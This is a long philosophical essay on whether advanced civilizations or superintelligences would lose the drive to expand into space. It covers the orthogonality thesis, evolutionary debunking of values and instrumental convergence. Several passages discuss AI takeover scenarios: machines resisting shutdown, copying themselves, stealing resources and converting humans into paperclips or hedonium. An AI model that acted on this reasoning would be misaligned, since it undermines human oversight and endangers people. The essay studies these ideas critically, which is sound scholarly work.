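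Many internalists also hold a weaker view than the argument requires. Some think that moral judgments motivate only people who are psychologically normal, or only those who are practically rational. A machine might not meet these conditions. Evolved social beings seem more likely than machines to meet a condition like psychological normality, though it is unclear what would count as normal for an alien species. Other internalists think that a stronger motive can override the moral one, as in Bostrom's case of standing desires.

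Dung then grants the strongest version of internalism, on which a sincere moral judgment always motivates, and argues that even this would not make a superintelligence moral. His example is an amoralist, a person who understands moral theory very well but has no inclination to act on it. She might be a professor of moral philosophy who gives other people excellent advice. Strong internalists usually accept that such a professor could exist, but they say that she isn't making real moral judgments. Perhaps when she says that someone "ought" to keep a promise, she only means that other people would call it right.

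The same would apply to a superintelligence that said killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips. Strong internalism implies that the machine was not making a sincere moral judgment, but Dung calls this "not comforting" because it doesn't imply that the machine would stop.

His reply creates a dilemma for the argument from moral truth. If a moral judgment is genuine only when it motivates, then great intelligence no longer guarantees genuine moral judgments. If understanding moral theory is enough, intelligence probably brings that understanding but may not bring any motive. A defender could say that the professor lacks some knowledge, and so is less intelligent than she could be. But that knowledge would not improve her predictions or plans, so she could lack it and still be, in Bostrom's sense, as intelligent as anyone.

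### The argument from the meaning of intelligence

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) dispute Bostrom's sense of "intelligence". They argue that people who warn about superintelligence use the word in two senses. These people mean general intelligence, like that of humans but greater, when they predict that machines will escape human control, but instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways of reaching a given goal, when they defend the orthogonality thesis. Müller and Cannon think that each claim is true in its own sense, but that the two can't be combined to show that superintelligence threatens humanity.

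Their own conclusion is only that nobody has yet given a sound version of the argument. To reach the conclusion that a superintelligence would revise its final goals, one would need three premises:

1. A mind that could take over the world must be able to step back from its current task and work out what else is relevant.
2. A mind that can do that can also examine its final goals.
3. A mind that examines its final goals will revise the bad ones.

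The premise about stepping back is plausible. Existing chess programs play far better than any human, but they are not dangerous, because they have no information about anything beyond the board. Omohundro's imagined chess machine becomes dangerous by working out that more computing power and a secure supply of electricity would help it win. Müller and Cannon contrast a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who must keep working out what the problem is. Settling a galaxy would take something like the general's ability, since nobody could write orders in advance for every star.

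Müller and Cannon then imagine AlphaGo+++, a vastly improved version of a program that plays Go. On the usual account, it could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" and decide to kill all humans to improve its chances, but it could never think "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". They see no reason why it could have the first thought but not the second, and write that the line "seems to be arbitrary".

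Häggström's reply, that the machine could consider such thoughts and still keep its goal, relies on the difference between considering a claim and accepting it. Greater intelligence makes some claims harder to accept, such as the claim that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means "wins more games of Go" to AlphaGo+++, then the claim that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, other things being equal, is false by its standard, and it rejects the claim because it reasons well. Häggström admits that this would change if "better" had an objective meaning that any intelligent agent had to care about, so his reply depends on rejecting the argument from moral truth.

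Müller and Cannon list four things that might stop a superintelligence from improving its goals: it might be unable to reflect on them, be able but unwilling to, reflect on them without revising them, or revise them without acting on the new ones. They object that humans sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. Häggström agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals and would act on whichever goals it had afterwards. He is unsure how often it would reflect on its goals, but expects it would seldom revise them.

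His reason is that a mind needs a standard to compare two goals, and its present goal is that standard until the goal changes. A paperclip maximizer that considers protecting ecosystems instead will ask which choice leads to more paperclips, so it will usually keep its goal even after reflecting on it.

Müller and Cannon's own example fits this reply well. Their general may decide to lose a battle to win the war. She has then changed an instrumental goal for the sake of another goal, which she hasn't questioned. Their better examples include an adult who lets a young child win at chess because the point of playing is for both of them to enjoy it, and someone who abandons a game because something more important has come up, but these players already cared about things other than chess.

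The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't rise above its narrow view and see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström replied that switching would show that the machine's final goal had never been simply to make paperclips. It must have been something like "make paperclips until you find a worthier goal". He concedes that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a mind can have a stable final goal, which is part of what the two sides dispute.

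His reply works best for an agent with a single, clearly defined goal. A being with several final goals can judge one by the others, and Müller and Cannon point out that people often reflect on their goals when those goals conflict. A species that wanted to spread but also hated cruelty could object to its own conquests as cruel. Häggström instead attributes human flexibility to people not knowing clearly what they want. On either explanation, evolved beings would probably revise their goals more readily than a paperclip maximizer would. But reflection alone doesn't determine which goal would give way, so the species might give up expansion or become more tolerant of cruelty.

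### Whether learning requires caring

In a 2020 passage that Dung quotes, the philosopher Peter Railton suggested that learning to respond properly to evidence and learning to respond properly to ethically relevant features of a situation may depend on each other. If so, the ability to respond to ethical features might be "not easily removed without serious impairment of other aspects of general intelligence". Part of his evidence is that psychopaths have cognitive deficits as well as moral ones.

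Railton's hypothesis is about what happens by default, so it is more relevant to real civilizations than many arguments about possible minds. He does not claim that an amoral superintelligence is impossible, but if he is right, most beings that became intelligent enough to travel between stars would have become more ethically responsive along the way.

Dung replies that the orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from final goals and does not cover moral reasoning. A superintelligence might write the world's best ethics papers without wanting to follow their advice. He argues that refuting the thesis would require showing that a mind cannot have or learn certain problem-solving abilities without particular final goals.

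This is a good answer to anyone who infers good behaviour from skill at moral reasoning, but it is less clearly an answer to Railton. If responding properly to another creature's pain includes being moved by it, he is suggesting the kind of dependence that Dung asks for, in which minds that don't learn to care also learn other things less well. That is an empirical hypothesis, and evidence about a few human psychopaths can't establish it for minds in general. Dung leaves open whether developers could train a system to handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks whatever goal they used.

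He also considers the objection that humans often revise their final goals. He replies first that people's real final goals may be basic biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody reasons themselves out of. His second reply is that humans and machines are very different, so intelligence and final goals might be orthogonal in machines but not in humans. This defends the thesis for AI but concedes that evolved beings may be an exception. Someone who thinks that advanced aliens outgrow expansion can therefore accept the thesis for AI and rely on that exception.

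### The argument from debunking

Neither moral truth nor the meaning of "intelligence" singles out expansion as a goal that would go. An evolutionary debunking argument might, with a fourth premise that links the belief to a desire:

1. A being believes that expansion is good because natural selection favoured ancestors who were inclined to believe it.
2. Selection would have favoured that inclination whether or not the belief was true.
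3. Once the being learns this, it is no longer justified in the belief.
4. A being that stops believing that expansion is good will stop wanting it.

Sharon Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) gives the most influential account of how selection might shape values in this way. People in almost every culture judge that they should protect their own lives, care more for their children than for strangers and repay those who help them. Creatures with the opposite tendencies would have left fewer descendants, because they would have endangered themselves and attacked their own young. Street thinks that if humans had evolved to be more like lions, men might often have felt that they ought to kill other men's children.

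Street compares two explanations of why the familiar judgments helped our ancestors. On the *tracking account*, the judgments are true, and recognising such truths was useful. On the *adaptive link account*, the judgments connected situations with responses that helped the creature reproduce, much as a reflex pulls a hand away from a hot surface. Street prefers the adaptive link account because it is simpler and clearer, and better explains why people make these judgments rather than others. The adaptive link account would easily explain expansion too. A creature that saw empty land as a reason to move in would have left descendants there, whether or not moving in was good.

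If evolution had nothing to do with moral truth, a being that trusts its evolved values could be right only by luck, like a sailor who sets out for Bermuda and lets the wind and tides steer the boat. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* objects that if people have recognised some moral truths, a purely evolutionary explanation of their moral beliefs is incomplete, just as it would be for their mathematical beliefs. The objection is sound, but someone who uses it to defend the goodness of expansion would have to show that people recognised this goodness as a truth and didn't merely inherit a taste for expansion.

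### Losing a belief and losing a want

Kahane explains that debunking applies to beliefs about attitudes, not to the attitudes themselves. A being that stopped believing in expansion might still want to expand, depending on how the desire is related to the belief.

Two passengers on a colony ship might have different reasons for going. One goes out of duty, because she believes that a universe with more life is better. If she lost that belief, she would probably want to go home. The other has always longed to see new places. He could accept the whole evolutionary explanation for this longing, stop thinking of it as noble, and still feel it as strongly as before.

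Street thinks that our ancestors had basic motivational tendencies long before they could make reflective judgments, and that this ability was added on top of them. A chimpanzee, for example, defends its offspring without any theory about what it ought to do. On her account, taking away the reflective judgments would therefore leave most inherited motives in place.

Street says that people can notice an evolved tendency, step back from it, and decide to disavow and fight it. This is the most promising passage for someone who thinks advanced beings would give up expansion. But if people have to fight a tendency, they still have it, and they need some other value as a reason to fight it. Premise 4 of the view that expansion is a relic says that beings who recognise a want as inherited will lose it. Debunking therefore supports this premise only when the want depends on a belief.

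No longer seeing the longing to expand as a good reason to act might affect a civilization more than an individual. Interstellar settlement would probably need enormous public spending, which people would have to justify to one another. If most citizens still felt the longing but didn't think it justified the expense, they might stop paying for the ships. How likely this is depends on how the civilization makes decisions, and a few enthusiasts with their own ship could go without persuading anyone else.

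### How far the debunking spreads

A being that discarded every value that natural selection had given it would lose much more than the drive to expand. Street questions whether reason could correct the bad values and keep the good ones, arguing that people can evaluate a value only by using other values. If selection distorted all of them, reflection means sorting through contaminated materials with "contaminated tools".

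Evolution can explain the values that favour staying at home, such as caution, attachment to familiar places and fear of strangers, at least as easily as it explains the drive to expand. Kahane notes that debunking explanations can apply to both sides of a dispute. In that case the being would lose its justification for thinking that expansion is good and for thinking that restraint is better.

Street argues that moral realism must be wrong because it implies that most of our evaluative judgments are mistaken, which she considers far-fetched. She doesn't want people to abandon their values. In her view, values depend on the attitudes of the beings that have them, so there is no independent truth that evolution could have led them away from. Kahane points out that debunking arguments presuppose objective values. A being that agreed with Street could learn exactly how selection had shaped it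 and consistently keep its love of expansion.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, try to limit the debunking without giving up objective values. They draw on the nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, who thought people could reason their way to "the point of view of the universe", from which one individual's good matters as much as any other's. De Lazari-Radek and Singer argue that evolution explains why people favour themselves and their relatives, but doesn't explain this impartial principle. In their view, evolution gave humans a general ability to reason because reasoning is useful, and that ability also lets them grasp truths that have no survival value.

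A critic of expansion would most like this version of debunking to be true. A species' desire to fill the galaxy with its own descendants looks like favouring relatives on a very large scale. If de Lazari-Radek and Singer are right, intelligent beings could reject that desire and still have a morality to live by.

However, Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, argues that their position undermines itself. The impartial principle is empty without an account of what is good or bad for individuals, and the belief that pain is bad is one of the easiest to explain by evolution, since animals that dislike pain avoid injury and leave more descendants. If an evolutionary explanation is enough to debunk partiality, it also debunks the belief that suffering is bad, and any way to rescue that belief could rescue partiality too. Kahane suggests that the ideals most likely to survive thorough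 debunking would be odd ones, such as a life of ascetic contemplation or celibate communion with God.

One attempt to defend moral realism, which Kahane discusses, is Skarsaune's *Darwin and moral realism* (2011). If pain really is bad, then evolution gave animals a true belief when it made them averse to pain, even though it selected for survival, not truth. This may be a fair defence, but a committed expansionist could use the same reasoning to argue that if settling new worlds really is good, evolution happened to give her ancestors a true belief too.

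Roger Crisp (2025), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, a paper named after de Lazari-Radek and Singer's, raises the different objection that selection favours a mixture of concern for oneself and for one's family, so it doesn't straightforwardly explain the belief that one should care *only* about oneself. Pure selfishness may therefore escape debunking as easily as pure impartiality. Crisp has nonetheless become more sympathetic to de Lazari-Radek and Singer's conclusion. He imagines visiting one planet whose inhabitants waste value for no reason and another whose inhabitants sacrifice their own good for others, and he doubts the rationality of the wasteful ones more. But he also thinks that philosophers should suspend judgment when equally capable colleagues disagree with them, and these questions have long divided capable philosophers.

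A more modest kind of debunking would reduce a being's confidence in each value according to how strongly selection had shaped it. This approach, which Kahane considers in his 2011 paper, avoids the conclusion that no value is justified. But a being that applied it consistently would give up its belief that pain is bad before its belief that expansion is good, because hardly anyone doubts that selection gave humans an aversion to pain, while the evidence that it gave them a desire to explore is disputed.

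Debunking is also hard to combine with the argument from moral truth. Debunking assumes that evolution gave intelligent beings unreliable beliefs about what is good, so anyone who also argues that they will discover the truth has to explain how they could get there from those beliefs. De Lazari-Radek and Singer at least offer an explanation, but the principle it leads to may not support staying at home.

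### Whether morality would forbid expansion or require it

Even if intelligent beings always came to act on the moral truth, they might still expand into space. A morality of individual rights would forbid them to conquer inhabited worlds. Müller and Cannon say AlphaGo+++ ought to be able to think that dominating the world would suppress others and might violate their rights. But an uninhabited planet has nobody to suppress, so morality would forbid settling it only if the untouched planet itself, or whatever might have evolved there later, had some value.

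Total utilitarianism could have the opposite implication. On this view, the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being, so adding happy lives makes the world better. Suppose a civilization could settle $k$ more star systems, each supporting $n$ lives with average well-being $w$, at a total cost $C$ to everyone else. Settling them would change the total by:

$$\Delta V = k\,n\,w - C$$

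If lives there would be even slightly good, a large enough $k$ could outweigh a very large cost, and the civilization would have a duty to expand. If the average life there would be bad, $w$ is negative and every new settlement makes things worse. A utilitarian who cares about average rather than total well-being would see no point in adding lives only as good as existing ones. So utilitarians who agree that only well-being matters could still disagree about whether to settle the galaxy.

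Häggström discusses an extreme case from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. If pleasure is the only good, a morally motivated superintelligence would have strong reasons to turn all the matter it could reach into "hedonium", the arrangement of matter that produces the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains are very inefficient by this measure, so it would convert them too. Bostrom suggests a compromise in which humanity keeps the Milky Way while about a hundred billion other galaxies become hedonium. Bentham's Bulldog accepts the harsher implication that if killing everyone would be objectively good, then we should be killed. Müller and Cannon see some arguments for thinking that human extinction would be ethically best, and mention that it might not involve harming anyone. A species that reached that conclusion about itself and acted on it would not expand into space.

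If there is one moral truth and every sufficiently intelligent being acts on it, advanced civilizations should end up with much the same policy on expanding into space, unless morality leaves them a free choice. Häggström describes changing goals as a path through the space of possible goals. The orthogonality thesis implies that a path could end almost anywhere, while the Moral Realism Tall Order implies that all paths end at the same place. He credits Armstrong with an intermediate possibility, that there are a limited number of endpoints. The view that advanced beings give up expansion requires most paths to end at restraint, and neither moral realism nor internalism implies that they do.

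A species could even give up its inherited drive to expand and still keep expanding. Its members might come to see their desire to settle new worlds as a product of natural selection, stop caring about spreading their own kind, and adopt impartial benevolence instead. If they then concluded that the galaxy should contain as many happy lives as possible, they would have a moral reason to launch the same probes.

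## The view that expansion is a drive left over from biological evolution

Ćirković gives the fullest argument that advanced civilizations would lose the urge to expand. He expects them to stop being biological, and argues that the urge will then lapse because biology produced it. His argument does not rely on moral truth or on anyone seeing through their own motives.

He criticizes people who expect humans to become "posthuman", for example by copying their minds into computers. Most of them explain human behaviour by natural selection, but they also expect posthumans to keep spreading and multiplying. He calls this "just new means toward old ends" and thinks it is contradictory.

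### The Empire-State and the City-State

He is describing civilizations that have survived their dangerous early period and can use all the energy in their own planetary system. On the scale the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964, they are Type II civilizations. A Type III civilization would use the energy of a whole galaxy.

Ćirković compares two paths from there. An "Empire-State" regards the limits to growth as soft. It spreads from star to star and increases its population for as long as it can, so it heads towards Type III. A "City-State" regards the limits as hard, and sets some of them itself. It stays compact and tries to use its resources more efficiently, above all for computing. It might fetch material from neighbouring systems, but it would not settle them.

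He admits that both models are extreme and that real civilizations would mix them. He also expects the City-State to watch the Galaxy closely with telescopes and tiny probes, much as Greek city-states kept scouts abroad.

An earlier paper explains what there is to optimise. Ćirković and Bradbury (2006), in *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*, start from a physical limit on computing. (SETI is the search for extraterrestrial intelligence.) An ordinary computer that uses energy $E$ at temperature $T$ can process at most

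$$I_{\max} = \frac{E}{k_B\,T \ln 2}$$

bits of information, where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, this comes to about $3.5 \times 10^{20}$ bits per joule. At 2.7 kelvins, the temperature of the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang, it is about 110 times as many. A civilization that cares about computing therefore has a reason to keep its computers cold. Ćirković and Bradbury suggest that it would move to the outskirts of the Galaxy, where there is less starlight to warm them.

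### Why the motive would lapse

Ćirković's central argument starts from the claim that species fill every available habitat because natural selection favoured the variants that did, not because doing so is essential to life or intelligence. If another mechanism had dominated evolution, such as genetic drift, in which genes become common or rare by chance, living things might have behaved differently. He thinks the same is true of the wish to have many descendants.

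He then assumes, drawing on the historian of science Steven J. Dick, that advanced civilizations become postbiological. Dick (2003) argues in *Bringing Culture to Cosmos* that machines would replace biological minds within about a thousand years of a civilization's first electronic computers. If civilizations last for a billion years, only about one in a million would still be biological.

Ćirković illustrates the result with Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora* (1997), in which uploaded minds live in virtual cities. They have no genes to pass on, no infants to protect and no competitors for food, and they can copy themselves whenever they like. Motives such as leaving numerous offspring become "marginal, if not entirely extinct", and most of the motivation for an Empire-State disappears too. The beings' wants are supposed to change because their way of life does. This differs from premise 4 because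 they don't have to become wiser or learn where their wants came from.

The argument's weak step is inferring that the motive will end when selection does. Selection explains how a want arose, but a creature keeps it because of how its brain works now. A well-fed house cat still stalks birds. In a biological species, mutations might slowly remove a trait that selection no longer maintains. But computers copy files almost perfectly, so uploaded minds might keep their ancestors' wants for longer.

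*Diaspora* is also an awkward example for this view, because its characters have lost the biological motives and travel anyway. Ćirković notes that they can send copies of themselves on intergalactic trips using few resources, and that they are "expanding freely, in many different ways". A civilization also wouldn't need a strong or constant motive to expand, since an occasional quarrel or burst of curiosity would be enough. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) points out that settlers could fill the Galaxy quickly if each colony launched one ship every 10,000 years, "for any reason".

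A reader of Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar flight that summarised the argument in 2008, asked why such a civilization would still want to survive. Biology produced that desire too, and the City-State, which plans over cosmological timescales, clearly hasn't lost it. Ćirković could answer that survival is useful for whatever else the civilization wants, so it would remain a goal even without the instinct. But expansion might remain a goal for the same reason.

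Ćirković's later work is a small piece of evidence against premise 4. In *The nutshell kings* (2022), he defends human settlement of space and praises "evolutionary traditions of expanding into available ecological and creative niches". This doesn't contradict his earlier argument, since present-day humans are still biological. But he admires the tendency to expand even though he believes evolution gave it to humans.

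### The Intelligence Principle as a replacement

If the old motives lapse, a postbiological civilization needs another motive, and Ćirković suggests the one in Dick's Intelligence Principle. According to this principle, the main driving force of cultural evolution is "the maintenance, improvement and perpetuation of knowledge and intelligence", and a society that can improve its intelligence will do so.

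Dick admits that nobody has a widely accepted theory of cultural evolution, and that he is extrapolating from current trends. He defends the principle by arguing that knowledge and intelligence bring an advantage. In his account, *Homo sapiens* outcompeted other human species because it was more intelligent, and societies seek better education and technology to get ahead. A society that passed up the chance to become more intelligent would do so "at its own peril".

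The peril comes from competitors, so the principle fits the City-State poorly. If competition is fierce enough to force every society to improve its intelligence, it may also favour societies that take more territory. If competition has ended, as it has for the minds in *Diaspora*, Dick loses his main reason for expecting the principle to hold. Ćirković could still treat the love of knowledge as a taste that such civilizations happen to have, but he would need a new argument that most of them have it.

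A civilization devoted to knowledge might still spread beyond its home planet. Dick suggests that machine intelligences would prefer not to be confined to planets and could roam the Galaxy as self-replicating probes. He also expects them to try "incessantly" to learn about young cultures. Ćirković would reply that telescopes and tiny probes can gather this knowledge without settling anything. This seems right for observation, but less so for experiments or calculations that need a great deal of energy. Dick also says that how such beings would use their knowledge "remains a value question".

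### Delay, cost, ethics, politics and history

Ćirković adds several arguments that would apply even if the motive survived. One is that growth beyond some size makes a civilization less efficient because signals take too long to cross it. No signal travels faster than light, and the Galaxy is roughly 100,000 light years across, so a question sent from one side to the other would get an answer after about 200,000 years. A computer whose parts must constantly exchange results gains nothing from a part that far away.

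This is a good argument against building one galaxy-sized mind, but it applies less to a civilization whose parts can function independently. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) makes a similar distinction about expansion beyond a supercluster of galaxies. Losing contact makes distant settlements much less valuable if the civilization values knowledge that all its members share, but settling further away is still worthwhile if it values the happiness or beauty of each place in itself.

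Ćirković thinks interstellar expansion will probably always take substantial resources, and that it would take far more where others already live and resist. He finds the record of European colonialism ambiguous but judges that the colonial powers lost more than they gained. He also denies that a civilization would have to leave when its star ran out of fuel. Fusion in a star turns less than 1% of its mass into usable energy. The gravitational field of the remnant, such as a white dwarf or black hole, holds at least ten times as much, which could support a careful civilization for an immensely long time.

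The point about energy shows that a civilization could stay where it is, not that staying would be better. The claim that expansion takes too many resources also looks weaker now, partly because of Ćirković's own later work. Sandberg and colleagues, including Ćirković, rely on an earlier calculation that a civilization could use the resources of one solar system to send probes to practically every solar system in a large part of the visible universe. Building more probes at stops along the way would take few resources and little time. If that is right, a Type II civilization could expand into empty space with relatively few resources, and only conquest would still require many.

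The ethical argument is that colonists would contaminate or replace whatever lived on the worlds they settled. Ćirković cites NASA's decision to change the final course of its Galileo spacecraft so that it could not carry microbes from Earth to Jupiter's moon Europa. He allows that a species might be justified in harming alien life if it had to in order to survive, but the City-State shows that survival doesn't require expansion. And if another intelligent species already controls the resources, taking them is aggression. These are serious reasons to leave living worlds alone, but they don't apply to lifeless ones.

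His political argument is that an expanding civilization needs large military or colonial forces, which its rulers could use to tyrannize their own citizens. Since a compact civilization could also become totalitarian, he claims only a "weak imbalance" in favour of the compact one.

Ćirković calls the argument from human history "admittedly weakest". Historians know of countless city-states, from Greece to the Mayan lands, but he counts no more than two dozen empires, so he concludes that colonial expansion has been the exception. This count gives a small town the same weight as Rome. The two categories also overlap, since Athens was a city-state with an empire, as he mentions when he discusses tyranny.

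### Machines that never had the drive

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue that humans wrongly associate intelligence with a wish for power. Among our primate ancestors, intelligence helped individuals to dominate others and to reproduce. But in their view, intelligence doesn't create a drive to dominate any more than horns do. Animals got their survival instinct from natural selection, which AI systems never went through.

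One of LeCun and Zador's examples compares male and female Asian elephants. Females live in close cooperative groups with no clear dominance hierarchy, while males often fight for dominance. Since the two sexes are presumably about equally intelligent, LeCun and Zador suggest that testosterone explains the difference. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has replied that even a machine with no survival instinct has a reason to resist being switched off, because it can't complete its task once it is off.

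Heylighen attributes the difference between animals and machines to the way living things maintain themselves. An organism has to keep rebuilding its own parts from food, water and air, or it dies. Some things are therefore good for it and others bad, and he thinks all value begins with this distinction. A thirsty animal goes looking for water, whereas a river does nothing to stop itself from drying up.

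A large language model, an AI trained to predict text, doesn't rebuild itself. Data centre staff keep it running, and users give it goals. Heylighen calls such a system "allotelic", from the Greek for "other" and "goal". He adds that people keep the AI systems they find useful, and that this selection favours submissiveness, even flattery, over a desire to dominate.

This is a plausible reason to expect that machines won't share an animal's concern for itself. But "allotelic" describes only where a goal came from. If an engineer built a machine to settle as many stars as possible, its goal would come from outside, and the machine might pursue it as single-mindedly as an animal looks for water.

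### The argument from relevance

Heylighen also rejects the orthogonality thesis for language models. He applies to them his argument from the frame problem, that an agent needs values to tell it which of its countless options are relevant:

1. If a model writes a 500-word answer and can choose each word from 10,000, there are $10{,}000^{500} = 10^{2000}$ possible answers. No computer could evaluate them all, even if it used every particle in the universe, so faster machines don't solve the problem.
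2. A measure of how good the finished answer is won't be enough, because the model needs to know at each step whether it is going in the right direction.
3. The model manages this by picking a likely continuation, and it learned what is likely from human writing, which mixes facts with values. After "Killing innocent people is", the model is far more likely to write "evil" than "a type of motor sport".
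4. The model's values therefore do part of its thinking. An engineer who removed them, hoping to keep only the intelligence, would bring back the impossible search.

He concludes that a language model asked to maximise paperclip production would discuss machinery and materials, and would never suggest using human bodies as a raw material, because that idea is too far from anything it learned from people.

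However, a model's sense of what is relevant can vary independently of its values. To predict human writing, it has to learn what both cruel and kind characters would say. Heylighen accepts that users can sometimes bypass a model's safeguards and get harmful help. A model that is tricked into explaining how to make a bomb had the same knowledge of chemistry when it refused. The same knowledge can evidently serve different values, which is close to the orthogonality thesis.

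Heylighen uses the same reasoning against instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals have reason to pursue some of the same means. An AI that tried to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to consider termites, rust, sunspots and nesting birds, and then every way of dealing with each. It might replace wood with metal to stop the termites and end up with more rust. He is right that this task would never end, but the AI could remove the obstacles it knew about without first listing all of them. It could also benefit from a second power station without foreseeing every use for the electricity.

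The argument from relevance also poses a problem for the claim that machines would lack the drive to expand. If language models absorb the values in human writing, they will absorb the ambitions too. Heylighen expects them to learn mostly what authors consider acceptable, and many authors consider settling other planets acceptable, even noble. A machine could therefore acquire a drive to expand from human writing without having evolved.

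### Never having a drive and giving one up

LeCun, Zador and Heylighen think machines would lack the drive from the start. This is easy to confuse with the claim that a being with the drive would discard it once it became wiser. Both claims lead people to expect advanced beings that don't want to expand, but they need different evidence.

The claim about machines is consistent with the orthogonality thesis. LeCun and Zador write that intelligence doesn't provide a goal, "merely the means to achieve it", and that it can serve whatever goals people set. Bostrom says much the same, and also expects that machines need not share the motives of evolved creatures. Even Heylighen, who rejects that thesis, says that being able to reason like a human doesn't imply a human desire for power.

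None of this shows that a being would discard a drive it already had. People who have never smoked don't crave cigarettes, but this doesn't mean that smokers lose the craving when they learn how nicotine works. If anything, LeCun and Zador's premise makes it harder to defend the claim that a being would discard such a drive, because if intelligence doesn't create a drive to dominate, it isn't clear why more intelligence would remove one.

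How a civilization becomes postbiological matters a great deal to whether it loses the drive to expand, though Ćirković says it doesn't matter for his purposes whether this happens through uploads, robots or some other route. If robots that never had the drive replaced the original population, the civilization might stop expanding without anyone changing their mind. Uploads would start out wanting whatever the original people wanted, so Ćirković would have to explain why they stopped wanting to expand. They could perhaps edit the drive out of themselves, but they would need a reason to do so.

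Robots might also have the drive, because their designers would still be biological. A species that longed to fill the Galaxy might build machines to do it. Dick allows that machine intelligences could have dark purposes, either because their makers programmed them that way or because they later evolved that way.

Heylighen also warns that if AI agents could copy themselves and the copies varied, selection might favour those that made the most copies. Such agents could develop goals of their own and compete with people for electricity. Self-replicating probes copy themselves by design, so a civilization with no wish to expand could send out a few to explore, and their descendants could eventually evolve a drive to expand.

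### Whether the City-State has new goals or only new means

Since Ćirković objects to "new means toward old ends", he presumably thinks the City-State has new ends, but he doesn't clearly say what they are. Efficiency isn't much of an end in itself, because a civilization has to be efficient at producing something, and that could be the same thing it wanted before.

Ćirković and Bradbury come closer to an answer. They assume that advanced civilizations will process information as efficiently as possible, and call this the "most controversial" of their assumptions. To defend it, they imagine one civilization that lives for pleasure and another that lives for great achievements. They say both would seek the greatest computing capacity and efficiency they could get. But this treats computing as a means to a final goal. Each civilization could have had its final goal since long before it stopped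 being biological, and animals also pursue pleasure.

If computing is a means, the City-State may have a reason to expand, because $I_{\max}$, the limit on computing, depends on energy as well as temperature. Cooling a computer from room temperature to 2.7 kelvins multiplies the limit by about 110, and so does collecting 110 times as much energy. Doing both would multiply it by about 12,000. A commenter on Centauri Dreams asked why optimisation and expansion should be mutually exclusive, and they aren't for a civilization that wants as much computing as possible.

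Sandberg, Ćirković and a colleague take this reasoning to its conclusion. The universe is cooling as it expands, so a joule saved until the far future could power up to $10^{30}$ times as much computation as it could now. They argue that a civilization that wanted to maximise computation would spread out early to secure raw materials, then lie dormant until the universe was cold enough. Such a civilization might look like a City-State for most of its history, although it would have begun as an Empire-State.

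Ćirković could reply that the City-State needs fast computing in one place more than it needs a large total amount of it. The City-State might also have a goal that it can fully satisfy with the resources of its own star, such as the comfort of a fixed population. Both goals are possible, but the physics of computing gives no reason to expect them.

A contented civilization might still want insurance. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) gives a simple condition for when it would pay to keep backups in other star systems:

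$$pV > c$$

Here $V$ is the value the civilization places on its survival and on preserving its knowledge and biological heritage, $p$ is the chance per billion years that a disaster would destroy it if it stayed in one place, and $c$ is the value of what it would give up for the backups. $V$ and $c$ have to be measured on the same scale, which would be hard in practice. But a City-State that hopes to last for billions of years presumably has a high $V$, and it could decide to build the backups without any urge to spread.

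The resources and delays involved in expansion would keep a civilization at home even if it still wanted an empire, so arguments based on them don't settle whether the City-State's final goals have changed. A better test would be a lifeless star that drifted so close that the City-State could use it with almost no resources, negligible delay and no harm to anyone. A civilization that had stayed compact only because distant matter took too many resources to use would take the star, while one that no longer wanted more than it had would leave it alone.

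## The view that expansion is useful for almost any goal

A civilization with no urge to expand might still take that star, because energy has so many uses. This is the main argument against premise 5, the claim that there would be no other reason to expand once the inherited urge was gone. The argument comes from people who study artificial intelligence, and it doesn't depend on an agent's ancestry.

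In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) defines a drive as a tendency that an AI system will have unless something explicitly counteracts it. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) gives the example of a chess-playing robot with no survival instinct. It will still try to stop anyone from turning it off, because it can't play chess when it is off. It will also try to copy itself onto other machines and steal resources. He names four basic resources (space, time, free energy and matter) and argues that having more of them helps with almost any goal.

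Bostrom developed this into the instrumental convergence thesis, which is that some things would improve an agent's chances of reaching its final goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He lists survival, keeping one's final goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. He adds that a more intelligent agent is more likely to notice what would help it. So if expansion is useful, greater intelligence should strengthen the motive to expand, which is the opposite of what premise 4 leads people to expect.

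### From one probe to much of the universe

Bostrom thinks there is no good reason to expect a superintelligence to want only enough computing power to run its own mind, and perhaps a pleasant virtual world. Such limited wants would make it much like Ćirković's City-State. They might seem likely because people often gather wealth to gain status, friends and influence, and a superintelligence may have nobody to impress.

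He argues that an agent with mature technology could turn basic matter and energy into almost anything. It could think faster or for longer, create new lives, or build backups and defences. Any of these projects could easily use up more than one planet.

Acquiring the resources would also take little effort. An agent that launches one successful self-replicating probe could in time gain a large part of the observable universe, provided nobody lives there already. Even a small benefit would justify that effort, which is why Bostrom's superintelligence that cares only about its home planet would still look elsewhere for resources. Each improvement to the planet's defences might be smaller than the last, but the effort needed to obtain materials would keep falling too, so the process might never end.

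Even a goal that sounds easy to complete might have no natural stopping point. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants to make 32 paperclips. After making and checking them, it still can't be certain that it made no mistake. Suppose it puts the chance of a mistake at one in a thousand, and each further test divides that chance by ten. The chance never reaches zero, so each test raises expected utility slightly. An agent that maximizes expected utility therefore keeps testing, and keeps acquiring resources for more tests, as long as no other action has a higher expected utility.

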